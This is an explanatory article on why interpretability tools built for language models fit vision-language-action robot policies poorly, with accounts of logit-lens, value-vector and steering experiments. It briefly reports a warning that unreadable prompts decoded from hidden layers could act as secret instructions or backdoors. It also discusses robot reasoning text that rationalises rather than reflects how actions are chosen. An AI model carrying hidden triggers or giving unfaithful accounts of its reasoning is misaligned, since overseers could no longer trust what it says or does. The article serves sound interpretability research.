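# Why interpretability tools built for language models do not transfer cleanly to vision-language-action robot policies

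## How these robot policies work and what the language-model tools assume

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The term dates to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also accepted images and had been trained by Google to output robot actions directly. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, most of the robots in the boom that followed use models with this basic architecture.

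Because a VLA contains a language model, researchers have tried to examine it with tools built for language models. These tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computation. They only partly transfer to VLAs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* gives two reasons, both of which stem from how VLAs produce motion. A VLA outputs robot actions instead of readable words, and researchers can test a change inside it only by letting the robot act, which takes a lot of resources.

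### From a camera image to a motor command

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether their policy, the program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, follows language. They gave a robot arm the command "put the scissors in the drawer" with five objects on a kitchen counter. They placed the requested object farther away than the other four, so a policy that could not understand the words would pick the right object only about 20% of the time.

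OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses the simplest method to turn such a scene into a movement (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A camera supplies one image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two pretrained vision networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn small patches of the image into vectors, and a two-layer projector converts these into the format a language model uses for words. The instruction enters as ordinary text tokens. The whole sequence passes through Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which produces seven tokens that translate into seven numbers: three for how the gripper should move, three for how it should turn and one for whether it should open or close. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes a new picture and the model starts over, about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. Getting the scissors into the drawer takes many such cycles, and each movement changes the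 picture on which the next one depends.

Llama 2 is a transformer. A transformer holds one vector for every position in its input, whether that position stands for an image patch or a word, and updates these vectors layer by layer. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. Every position computes a query, compares it with the keys of other positions and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well query and key match. The feed-forward part then processes each position alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that from one layer l to the next

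h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l).

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer as a set of parallel residual streams, one per input position, with every layer reading from the streams and writing its results back to them. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, W_U, to score each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

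The pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA is its backbone. In OpenVLA, the backbone does everything, including choosing the action. Most later designs use new components to choose the action.

### Three ways to output an action

OpenVLA treats a robot command as a very short text. For each of the seven dimensions, its designers took the range between the 1st and the 99th percentile of the training data, q₁ to q₉₉, and cut it into 256 equal intervals. Token k then stands for the interval

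from q₁ + k·w to q₁ + (k + 1)·w, where w = (q₉₉ − q₁)/256 and k = 0, …, 255.

Leaving out the extremes stops a few odd recordings from stretching all the intervals. Llama 2's tokenizer reserved only 100 slots for new tokens, so the designers overwrote the 256 least used entries of the vocabulary. The output step itself is the one for text, with h as the residual stream after the last layer:

P(token k) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))ₖ.

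This limits precision and slows the model down. On a scale from −1 to 1, each interval is 2/256 wide, about 0.008, and the model cannot express a finer difference. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single command takes seven passes through the network. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports 0.33 seconds per command on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

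π0-FAST, from the company Physical Intelligence, also outputs tokens but packs more into each. It predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands produced together. *FAST* (2025) describes the packing. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the course of each dimension over time as a sum of slow and fast waves. The method rounds the strengths of these waves, lists the slow waves first and compresses the list with byte-pair encoding, the technique that merges frequent letter sequences into single tokens in text. A FAST token therefore does not stand for one interval of one command, as an action token in OpenVLA does. The number of tokens per chunk also varies, as *SCALE* (2026) points out, while OpenVLA always uses seven per step. Decoding remains slow: Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, give about 750 milliseconds for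 a chunk that covers one second of motion.

Direct regression drops the vocabulary altogether. OpenVLA-OFT is a reworked OpenVLA in which Kim and colleagues replaced the output matrix with a small multilayer network (MLP), the action head. It maps the final residual stream straight to numbers:

â = MLP(h), with training that minimises the average of |â − a|,

where a is the action in a human demonstration. They also gave up decoding one token after another. The model receives empty placeholders for all the numbers it has to produce, lets every placeholder attend to every other and fills them in a single pass. For a chunk of 8 commands with 7 numbers each, that makes 56 numbers in one pass, where the original scheme would need 56 passes. The new version generated actions 26 times as fast.

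Flow matching, the method in π0.5, builds the action out of random noise. A separate, smaller network does the work, the action expert. For training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk a, draw noise ε of the same shape and blend the two:

a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure action).

As τ grows, the blend moves in the direction a − ε. The expert receives the blend, the value of τ and what the backbone has computed from the observation and the instruction, and it learns to predict that direction by minimising

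‖v(a_τ, observation, instruction) − (a − ε)‖².

When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and repeats the update

a ← a + δ·v(a, observation, instruction).

π0.5 takes ten such steps, so δ = 0.1. Suppose that for one motor the noise happens to be 0.8 and the right command is −0.2. A perfect expert would predict −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0 at every step. Each update would subtract 0.1, and after ten updates the value would arrive at −0.2. A real expert cannot know in advance which command a given piece of noise will lead to, so it predicts the average direction over all the demonstrated actions that fit and corrects itself as the noise clears.

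The signs here follow *Shallow-π* (2026). *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the paper on π0.5's predecessor, gives the target as ε − a. This does not fit its update rule, because adding ε − a would lead away from the action.

OpenVLA-OFT, which uses regression, produces the same action chunk every time it receives the same observation, but a flow-matching policy can produce different chunks from the same image and instruction because each run starts from different noise. This variation is useful when there are several good ways to reach for the scissors. A researcher comparing a changed run with an unchanged one has to use the same noise in both, or average over many runs, before attributing any difference to the change.

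### Action chunks and the link between backbone and expert

π0 and π0.5 produce 50 commands at a time. The robots do not carry out all of them. In the π0 experiments of Black and colleagues, robots that take 50 commands a second executed 25 and then computed a new chunk, so a new image influenced the motion every half second. Slower arms, at 20 commands a second, executed 16, which makes 0.8 seconds. The team also tried averaging overlapping chunks and found that this hurt performance. Between two chunks the robot moves open loop, meaning that nothing it sees can alter the commands already in the queue. *SmolVLA* (2025), the paper on a small open VLA, describes a way to shorten the gap: the robot sends off a new image while it is still working through the old chunk, and the software merges the two where they overlap.

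The action chunk changes the unit of study for interpretability. In a language model, one set of activations at the last position produces one token, whereas in a policy that outputs chunks, one set produces dozens of commands, so editing it affects a whole stretch of motion.

The action expert gets information about the scene through attention. As the backbone processes the images and instruction, each of its layers computes keys and values for every position, and the program stores them. In π0.5, the backbone and the expert each have 18 layers. At each expert layer, attention compares the queries of the 50 action positions with the stored keys of the matching backbone layer and the keys of the action positions, then returns a mixture of the corresponding values. The two networks have separate weights and interact only through attention. Their residual streams have different widths, 2,048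 numbers per position in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert, and only their queries, keys and values match in size.

Action positions can attend to backbone positions but not the reverse, so the backbone's stored keys and values stay valid through all ten flow-matching steps, and the large backbone has to run only once per chunk. For π0 with three cameras on a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues reported 14 milliseconds for the image encoders, 32 for the backbone and 27 for the ten expert passes together.

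π0.5 also still writes text. Before it moves, it generates a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the action depends on that subtask ŝ and no longer on the original instruction ℓ:

P(a, ŝ | observation, ℓ) = P(a | observation, ŝ) · P(ŝ | observation, ℓ).

The same backbone thus uses a vocabulary output for the subtask and also supplies keys and values to an expert that has no vocabulary output.

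*VLAFlow* (2026) distinguishes policies that share keys and values between the two networks layer by layer from policies whose expert reads the backbone's representations through separate cross-attention. In GR00T N1, NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, the expert reads only the output of the backbone's 12th layer. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports that using this middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than using the last one. SmolVLA uses only the first half of its backbone's layers, and its expert alternates between blocks that read the backbone and blocks in which the action positions attend to each other. Neither model uses the language model's last layers, which prepare the prediction of the next word, to generate actions.

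### The models in the studies, and the newest ones

Seven models recur in the interpretability literature. X-VLA, the only one not yet introduced, uses soft prompts, which are learned input vectors that identify the kind of robot and data for a shared transformer. The table gives the published figures for GR00T N1 in place of those for its successor, N1.5. The size listed for SmolVLA is the size of its backbone, as described in *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026).

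| Model | Size | Action output | Link between backbone and action output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7B | Seven tokens per command, 256 intervals per dimension | The backbone's own output matrix |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | Direct regression, chunks of 8 on LIBERO | Small action head on the last layer |
| π0-FAST | 3B | Compressed tokens, variable number per chunk | The backbone's own output matrix |
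| π0.5 | 3B, plus 300M in the expert | Flow matching, chunks of 50 | Expert attends to the backbone's keys and values at every layer |
| SmolVLA | 500M backbone, half its layers in use | Flow matching | Expert alternates between reading the backbone and self-attention |
| X-VLA | 0.9B | Flow matching | Soft-prompted transformer takes in backbone features and noisy actions |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.2B (N1) | Flow matching, chunks of 16 (N1) | Expert reads one middle layer by cross-attention (12th in N1) |

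Several of these models are no longer the newest in their line. π0.5 dates from 2025. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes it as widely used, with open weights, but not its maker's most advanced model. Physical Intelligence followed it in November 2025 with π*0.6, which *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) cites with the subtitle "a VLA that learns from experience". NVIDIA has reached GR00T N1.7, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), an interpretability study from October, examines both that version and π0.5. Researchers have also begun to build world-action models, a related family that combines choosing actions with predicting how the scene will change. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) is part of this work.

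Newer VLAs differ from older ones more in how they are trained than in how they output motion. Driess and colleagues found that a freshly added action expert damages the backbone, because the expert's early, random errors feed back into the pretrained weights. The robot then follows instructions less well. Freezing the backbone also failed, with those policies scoring 0%. They instead train the backbone on action tokens and the expert on flow matching at the same time, and block the expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. X Square Robot (2026) reports using a related method for Wall-OSS-0.5, an open model from May, in which action tokens shape the backbone during training and flow matching generates the commands that the robot executes. Results on a flow-matching model such as π0.5 are therefore more likely to hold for current systems than results on OpenVLA's 256 intervals.

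Most of the studies test these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka Emika Panda arm handles objects on a table. Kim and colleagues describe four suites of ten tasks each, with 500 expert demonstrations per suite. Spatial varies the scene layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should achieve, and Long contains tasks with many stages. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts (full attempts in which the policy acts on its observations) where the robot completes the task. The original OpenVLA averages 76.5% across the four suites, π0 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%. Because the best scores are already close to 100%, LIBERO is better for detecting damage from a change inside a policy than for detecting an improvement.

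Two models can score equally on LIBERO but output different kinds of numbers. The benchmark's demonstrations record each action as a change in the position of the arm's hand, but *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) fine-tuned X-VLA on LIBERO to output absolute positions. If a researcher adds 0.1 to an output, a model that outputs changes in position moves the hand a little farther on every step, while one that outputs absolute positions moves it toward a slightly different place.

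### The tools

Five tools make up most of the interpretability toolkit for language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers three of them: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation patching.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream h(l) after a middle layer l. It computes softmax(W_U · norm(h(l))), which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as unembedding an intermediate state into a distribution over tokens. Researchers can use it to see how a language model's prediction forms from layer to layer.

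A linear probe is a linear model, ẑ = w·h + b, that researchers train to predict a known quantity z from activations h. To train one on a robot policy, they run recorded trajectories through the policy, store the activations at each timestep and label each timestep with the value of z (*Progress Probes P²*, 2026).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the strengths f are zero. Each direction d is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person can recognise.

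*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) defines activation patching as copying internal states from a run on one input into a run on a contrasting input and measuring the effect on the output. If the patched states make the second run behave like the first, they carried information that affects the output.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The simplest form adds a direction d, scaled by a factor α, to the activations h (h ← h + α·d). One method that *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) tests on a vision-language model averages the differences between activations on clean and corrupted inputs, then adds a small multiple of that average (α = 0.005) at every layer.

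These tools can also work on models that take images as input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reviews probing, patching, the logit lens and SAEs on models that answer questions about pictures. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* describes an experiment on one such model, LLaVA, in which removing an object's image tokens cut the model's accuracy in identifying the object by more than 70%. But these models all answer in words, while robot policies output actions.

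### What the tools rely on

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists seven properties of text transformers that the tools take for granted and calls them "conveniences of one architectural choice". They include one residual stream, one output matrix, layers that are all alike, a single forward pass per output and a target token that a researcher can verify. The paper sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and concludes that between two and six of these properties disappear, depending on the design. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues also attribute part of the difficulty to the mixture of input and output types and to heads that combine a transformer with diffusion, the family of methods that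 includes flow matching.

When a robot policy lacks a property that a tool assumes, the tool still runs. The *Guide* warns that it will produce plausible numbers that no longer mean what they meant on a language model. For example, multiplying any vector of 2,048 numbers from the backbone of π0.5 by that backbone's vocabulary matrix gives a ranking of words, whether or not the action expert uses anything that the ranking reflects.

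We can tell from the architectures how much of each of the five named properties survives. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT each have one residual stream in the language-model sense, while π0.5 has two, one in the backbone and one in the expert. A direction found in the backbone cannot simply be added in the expert, because the expert's vectors have half as many dimensions and come from different weights. The effect of patching also depends on when it is done. While π0.5 is writing its subtask, replacing the backbone's final activations can change the subtask and, through it, the motion. Once the subtask is complete, the same replacement does not affect the motion, because the expert reads keys and values that the backbone's layers compute before the final activations.

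OpenVLA keeps a language model's output matrix, with 256 entries reassigned to robot actions. OpenVLA-OFT replaces that matrix with a multilayer network, which cannot be reduced to a single matrix. The action expert in π0.5 ends in a linear map, but its output is a velocity, which is a correction to a partly formed action. GR00T N1 has a separate decoder for each type of robot, so the same final activations can produce different commands on different robots.

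When all layers have the same structure, a researcher can compare layer 5 with layer 15 and interpret the difference as progress in one computation. In SmolVLA and GR00T N1, the action expert alternates between two kinds of block. Information about the scene can enter at one block but not at the next, so a sudden change between neighbouring layers may reflect only the difference in block type.

A language model makes one pass for each token. OpenVLA does too, and it needs seven tokens before the arm can move. In π0.5, the backbone runs once and the expert runs ten times, on an action that is almost pure noise at first and nearly finished at the end. Layer 12 of the expert therefore has ten different activations, and experimenters have to specify at which step they read or change them.

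The loss of a checkable target is probably the most serious problem, because researchers use that target to judge whether patching or steering worked. When a language model completes "The capital of France is", a researcher knows that the right token is "Paris" and can patch one layer and see within a single pass whether the probability of "Paris" has moved. Each OpenVLA demonstration also supplies a token to compare with, but a different token isn't necessarily wrong. The token for the neighbouring interval produces almost the same movement, and a different path to the scissors may be just as good as the demonstrated one. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 output only numbers. A researcher can measure how far an intervention shifts those numbers, but a large shift may be harmless, and a small one as the gripper closes may make the robot drop the scissors.

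## Reading hidden layers through the vocabulary

The logit lens lets a researcher read a language model's intermediate computation as a list of likely words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. It needs no training or labelled data.

To use the logit lens, a researcher runs the model on an input, takes the residual stream h at one layer and position, normalises it as the model would before its output step, and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U. Each vocabulary entry has a vector u in that matrix, and the entry's score is the dot product u·h. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three entries: "cup" with the vector (1, 0), "bowl" with (0, 1) and "run" with (−1, 1). Without normalisation, the scores are 2, 1 and −1, which softmax turns into 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so the lens reading at this layer is "cup". Researchers usually repeat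 this for every layer and position and plot the top words as a heatmap.

According to *PatchLens* (2026), early layers often give superficial or unrelated words, and later layers converge on the final answer. The method assumes that intermediate states lie in the same vector space as the output vocabulary, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls basis alignment. Training requires this only of the last layer. Even where the assumption holds, a reading shows what a state contains but not how the model will use it. *PatchLens* notes that later layers may overwrite the top word at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank near the top.

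The lens also works at image positions in vision-language models. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the positions covering a plate decode to uninformative words in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name already ranks first in the earliest layers.

### Feed-forward layers as weighted sums

Researchers can apply the same multiplication to a model's weights. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

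FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ.

Here x is the input to the layer, fᵢ(x) measures how active neuron i is for that input, and wᵢ is a fixed vector called the neuron's value vector. Because the layer adds its output to the residual stream, every wᵢ has as many entries as h, and we can use W_U to rank the vocabulary for it too. Raising fᵢ by 1 raises the score of a token with vector u by u·wᵢ, if we ignore the normalisation and everything the later layers do. The top tokens then serve as the neuron's name. In layer 14 of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 is built on, one value vector has "mouse", "keyboard", "keys" and the French "clavier" among its top ten tokens.

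*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related method, direct logit attribution, which projects everything a single layer adds to the residual stream for a given input onto the vocabulary. Value vectors, by contrast, don't depend on the input, so a researcher can name them without running the model. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) chose them over sparse autoencoders for this reason in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Open robot datasets are small and unlikely to cover everything a model learned before its robot training.

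### When the vocabulary entries are commands

OpenVLA still has an output matrix, so the logit lens runs on it without modification. But at the positions where the model produces an action, the top tokens mostly represent ranges of values in a robot command rather than words.

If a command dimension ranges from −1 to 1, each of its 256 intervals is about 0.008 wide. Suppose the model finally outputs token 140, which covers values from about 0.094 to 0.102. If the lens gives token 141 at a middle layer, the difference is 0.008, which is physically trivial. If it gives token 240, the difference is 0.78, enough to turn a small movement into nearly the largest one possible. In both cases, the lens output shows only that the tokens differ, as it would for "cup" and "bowl". Its probabilities can mislead in the same way. A layer that puts 20% on each of five neighbouring tokens looks uncertain,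 although all five stand for almost the same movement.

A simple fix is to convert the distribution back into a number by averaging the midpoints of the tokens' intervals, weighted by each token's probability. This restores the distances between commands, but the average can hide a choice between different movements. If half the probability is on moving left around a bottle and half on moving right, the average is to move straight into it. A researcher would therefore have to look at the distribution too.

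A token's meaning also depends on its position. In the order that *Spec-VLA* (2025) lists, token 140 shifts the gripper at the first of the seven positions but turns it at the fourth. Because OpenVLA scales each dimension to that dimension's training data, the same token can also stand for movements of different sizes. π0-FAST's tokens are even harder to read because they stand for merged pieces of a compressed chunk. Two tokens with neighbouring numbers need not describe similar movements, and one would have to decode a complete chunk to find out where the arm will go.

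### When the action has no vocabulary

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 generate motion without a vocabulary. A researcher can still multiply OpenVLA-OFT's last hidden states by Llama 2's original unembedding matrix, but the robot's commands come from the action head that replaced that matrix.

In π0.5, the action expert has no vocabulary to project onto. The backbone's final output also has no effect on the robot's motion, so *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, by Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, leaves out the backbone's last layer. A logit lens works best at the last layer of a language model, but in π0.5 that is the only backbone layer whose output never reaches the expert. The expert receives the outputs of earlier layers through keys and values, not through the unembedding matrix W_U.

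An experiment on π0, which also uses flow matching, shows that words decoded from the backbone can still carry information the policy uses. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, averaged the backbone's states at the instruction's positions over 20 demonstrations of each LIBERO task. Li then used the logit lens to turn the averages from an early layer into tokens, and gave π0 these tokens in place of the instruction. People could not read the resulting prompts, but with tokens from layer 1 the robot completed 92% of rollouts on the Object suite, 66% on Goal and 98% on Spatial, compared with 28%, 16% and 23% for a blank prompt. With tokens from layer 2, the figures fell to 73%, 19% and 85%. The readability of a lens reading is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy can use it. Li also warns that such prompts could serve as secret instructions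 or backdoors.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, rebuilt the lens for policies without an action vocabulary. Their action lens replaces W_U with the policy's own action output. In π0.5, this is the expert's final normalisation followed by its linear output map, R. At layer l of flow-matching step s, the estimate of the action is

â(s, l) = a(s) + δ·R(h(s, l)),

where a(s) is the partly formed action before the step and δ is the step size. With 18 layers and ten steps, the method gives 180 estimates for each chunk. The researchers recorded one successful LIBERO-Object rollout for each of four models: π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models. At every point where the policy computed a new chunk, they ran it again with a changed instruction, keeping the images and the starting noise the same, and measured the mean squared difference between the two estimates.

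Replacing the instruction with a random sentence generally changed the estimates most, asking for another visible object changed them less, and naming an object that was not in the scene changed them least. The gaps mostly grew toward the later steps, partly because a(s) includes the differences from all the earlier steps. The numbers also measure only the size of a change, not its direction. When Jiang and colleagues asked the same policies for another visible object in full LIBERO-Object rollouts, between 86.5% and 98.3% of the attempts still went toward the original object. The action lens estimates had changed with the new instruction, but they couldn't show that the robot would usually ignore it.

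The action lens returns quantities in the right units, but it loses the logit lens's appeal, that anyone can read the result. *X-Planner* (2026) describes a way to recover readable text through training. The planner represents its plan as a few vectors and is trained so that a frozen language model can reconstruct a written chain of reasoning from them. The same language model can then turn a plan into text for inspection. This works only for models trained this way, and fluent text may partly reflect the language model that writes it.

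### Value vectors before and after robot training

Häon and colleagues were the first to use value vectors on VLAs. They first asked whether a vision-language model's neurons stay readable after it has learned to control a robot. They drew 10 value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma and did the same for the VLA trained from it. A vector counted as readable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. They called the pattern semantic if the tokens were related in meaning, such as computer mice and keyboards, and non-semantic if a surface rule explained it, such as variable names in the same typographic style.

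Readable patterns, many of them semantic, appeared at similar rates before and after robot training. The researchers estimated that training had rewired under 25% of neurons for action prediction. They took this as evidence that the model's internal activity remains largely semantic even though it outputs only robot actions.

Another possible explanation is that training leaves weights unchanged when they have little effect on the action. One readable vector in the VLA's last layer has "javier", "jorge", "alberto" and other given names as its top tokens, and it is hard to see how that neuron would help a robot pick up a cup. The test shows that the names survive training, but the neuron that holds them could have stopped doing anything useful.

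Häon and colleagues also counted how many of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens. In both OpenVLA and the π0 model, action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer. They conclude that the models don't switch sharply from processing the task to computing control, but refine their actions from the earliest layers on. This conclusion depends on the basis-alignment assumption, which is weakest in early layers. A vector in layer 1 may point toward an action token but influence the action mainly through how later layers process it.

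They also compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. Action tokens accounted for almost all of the most significant changes, and the fine-tuned model concentrated on fewer of these tokens. The words most common in the DROID instructions appeared about 1.2 times as often as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for a particular robot seems to have mainly changed which action tokens the neurons promote.

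### Steering OpenVLA with "fast" and "slow" neurons

To find out whether the names correspond to anything in the robot's behaviour, the researchers forced groups of neurons to be active. They chose a set S of neurons with related top tokens and replaced each one's activation with a constant α at every step, which changes the layer's output by

Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x))·wᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S.

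In simulation, they ran OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, with ten rollouts per task. They selected "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons by hand and set α to values between 2 and 20. The robot's hand moved farther with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones, by 27.73% on average and up to 148.54% in some configurations.

The average combines matched comparisons with very different effect sizes, from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, though all ten were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The negative value means at least one comparison went slightly the wrong way, and a small effect can be significant when a test includes enough timesteps. The percentages also compare "fast" with "slow" rather than with the unmodified policy, so we can't tell from them which of the two changed the robot's speed. They measure displacement, which can increase when the robot moves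 faster even if it moves to the wrong place.

A further experiment tested which layers such clusters work in. The researchers grouped neurons automatically by the similarity of their top tokens and picked the clusters closest to the word "up", drawing them from the first half of the layers, the second half or all of them. Average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for the full network. The difference between late and full was negligible (an effect size of 0.062). This is what one would expect if a neuron's top tokens reliably describe its effect only near the output, where the neuron acts on the action tokens almost directly.

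### The trials on a physical arm

Häon and colleagues then tested π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The model had never seen this setup, so they fine-tuned it separately for two tasks. In 75 demonstrations, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket along a low, medium or high path. In another 120, it put a toy seal on a plate at low, medium or high speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the team could test whether steering could bring out variation that the model had seen only in the demonstrations.

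For each concept, they picked the six value vectors with the most matching words among their top ten tokens and set α to 10. The "slow" cluster included vectors for "safe", and the "fast" cluster vectors for "risk". They compared the steered policy with three baselines over ten rollouts each:

- the policy without any change
- six randomly chosen vectors, also set to 10
- the concept as an extra word in the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket"

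The "low" cluster produced the lowest paths and the "slow" cluster the smallest movements. Random vectors made little difference, and the extra words had a weaker effect than the steering. But the "high" and "fast" clusters produced motion much like that of the unmodified policy. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent its default motion as high and fast.

The penguin task shows a change in behaviour, because the arm carried out the steered commands. In the seal task, the researchers computed the commands of all the variants at once but executed only those of the unmodified policy. This let them compare the variants on identical images, but the trials cannot show what would have happened if the arm had moved slowly and the policy had received the resulting images. The prompt baseline was also easy to beat, because fine-tuning had used only one wording for the penguin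 task and two for the seal task, none of which included the extra words.

The token lists may explain why only one direction worked. One of the six "low" vectors has "low" and "high" alternating at the top of its list, and another has "low", "medium" and "high" together. One of the "high" vectors also includes "low". These neurons seem to represent height in general, so their labels don't show whether activating them will raise or lower the arm. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same kind of vector can have a different effect in another model or task.

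### Do value vectors work without action tokens?

The paper's abstract lists π0 as one of the two models, but the physical UR5 arm ran π0-FAST, which outputs actions as tokens. In π0-FAST, activating a neuron changes the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U used to label the neuron's value vector also selects the action tokens. In a flow-matching policy, the change would have to reach the action expert through the backbone's keys and values, and the expert does not use W_U. The UR5 trials therefore do not show that the method works on flow-matching actions.

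Jin and colleagues tried it on one such policy, π0.5, which they fine-tuned to make one arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, approach either red or yellow chips on a table. They projected the backbone's value vectors onto the vocabulary and picked six for each colour, using words such as "crimson" and "scarlet" for red and "golden" and "amber" for yellow. With the instruction fixed at "Approach the chips", they activated the red vectors, the yellow vectors or six random ones at a strength of 10, as in the UR5 trials. For comparison, they named the colour in the instruction and changed nothing inside the model.

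Each condition had ten rollouts, with the chips' positions balanced. Naming the colour in the instruction gave clearer results than using the value vectors. The motion the value vectors produced varied, overlapped with the motion from random vectors, and did not consistently bring the arm toward the right colour.

We can't attribute this failure to flow matching alone. The trial also used a different robot, and it used the vectors to select an object, which may be harder than making a movement slower or lower. The fine-tuning data also contained the colour words, so the instruction competed more strongly with the vectors than in the UR5 trials. Running the same height task on π0 and π0-FAST would separate the effect of flow matching from these other explanations.

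*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence to the contrary. It studied models that guide a robot through a building using written directions. One of them, DualVLN, generates its path with a diffusion policy. Its language model still had value vectors for "forward", "left" and "right", although it no longer outputs these words as commands. When the researchers set the "forward" neurons to 10 and the "turn" neurons to −10, forward moves rose by 3.2%, right turns fell by 0.8% and left turns fell by 19.3%. Favouring "left" over "right" in the same way raised left turns by 7.8% and lowered right turns by 3.0%. These changes go in the expected direction, so value vectors can apparently influence actions that the model doesn't output as words. But the test covered only five episodes and had no random neurons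 for comparison, and the UR5 and ALOHA trials both show how much that comparison matters.

### Policies that write before they act

Some robot policies produce readable text as well as actions. π0.5 writes a short subtask before it moves, and other models write several sentences about the scene, the plan and the next movement, which researchers call embodied chain-of-thought. A person can read this text without a lens, check it before the robot moves and even edit it. The text also restores the checkable target that robot actions lack, because a reader can see whether the model wrote "pick up the plate".

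The text is only useful as an explanation if the action depends on it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action. Its strict definition of faithfulness involves intervening on the text. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in a driving model's written decision, the car's planned path must turn right, regardless of what the camera image shows.

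In a related test on LIBERO, *Fast ECoT* (2025) made a policy output its action after only the first few reasoning steps and measured how far this action was from the one the policy produced after all of them. A large distance means the remaining steps mattered. The distance was notably small when the policy had to act before writing anything, so the policy had already determined much of the action without the text. The paper attributes this to the policy being built from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

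Foutter and colleagues found a similarly loose connection in Alpamayo, a family of driving models. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the reasoning a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. The researchers then trained a critic to score whether each reasoning step fits the scene and the previous step, and used its scores as a reward. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 18% over training on path error alone and by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action. But they point out that a policy can write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its action some other way, in which case the text is a rationalisation.

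Even when a robot's written plan faithfully reflects what it is trying to do, its actions may not carry out that plan. For example, a robot can write "grasp the handle" and then close its gripper beside the handle. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines this gap between the written plan and the physical outcome, and treats it as the main bottleneck because the plan is often correct or easy for an outside system to correct.

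Makowski and colleagues instead steered a model toward writing more. AwareVLN, one of their navigation models, decides at each call whether to reason in words or give a movement directly. It reasoned in 12% of calls with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a lower fisheye camera like the one on their robot. They took the average difference between its activations when it reasoned and when it acted directly, and added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to one layer at the first output token. The share of calls with reasoning rose to 20% at α = 0.5, 55% at 1, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4, while random vectors left it at 3% or below. Because the choice appears in the first token, they could test the vector on 306 recorded situations without moving a robot.

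The researchers then tested the steering on a real robot in eight scenes. They ran the unmodified policy first and, when an operator judged that it had failed, turned on steering with α = 3 to see whether it could recover. The success rate rose from 37.2% without steering to 74.4% with it, and the policy recovered in 59.3% of the failed runs. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries among the 27 failures.

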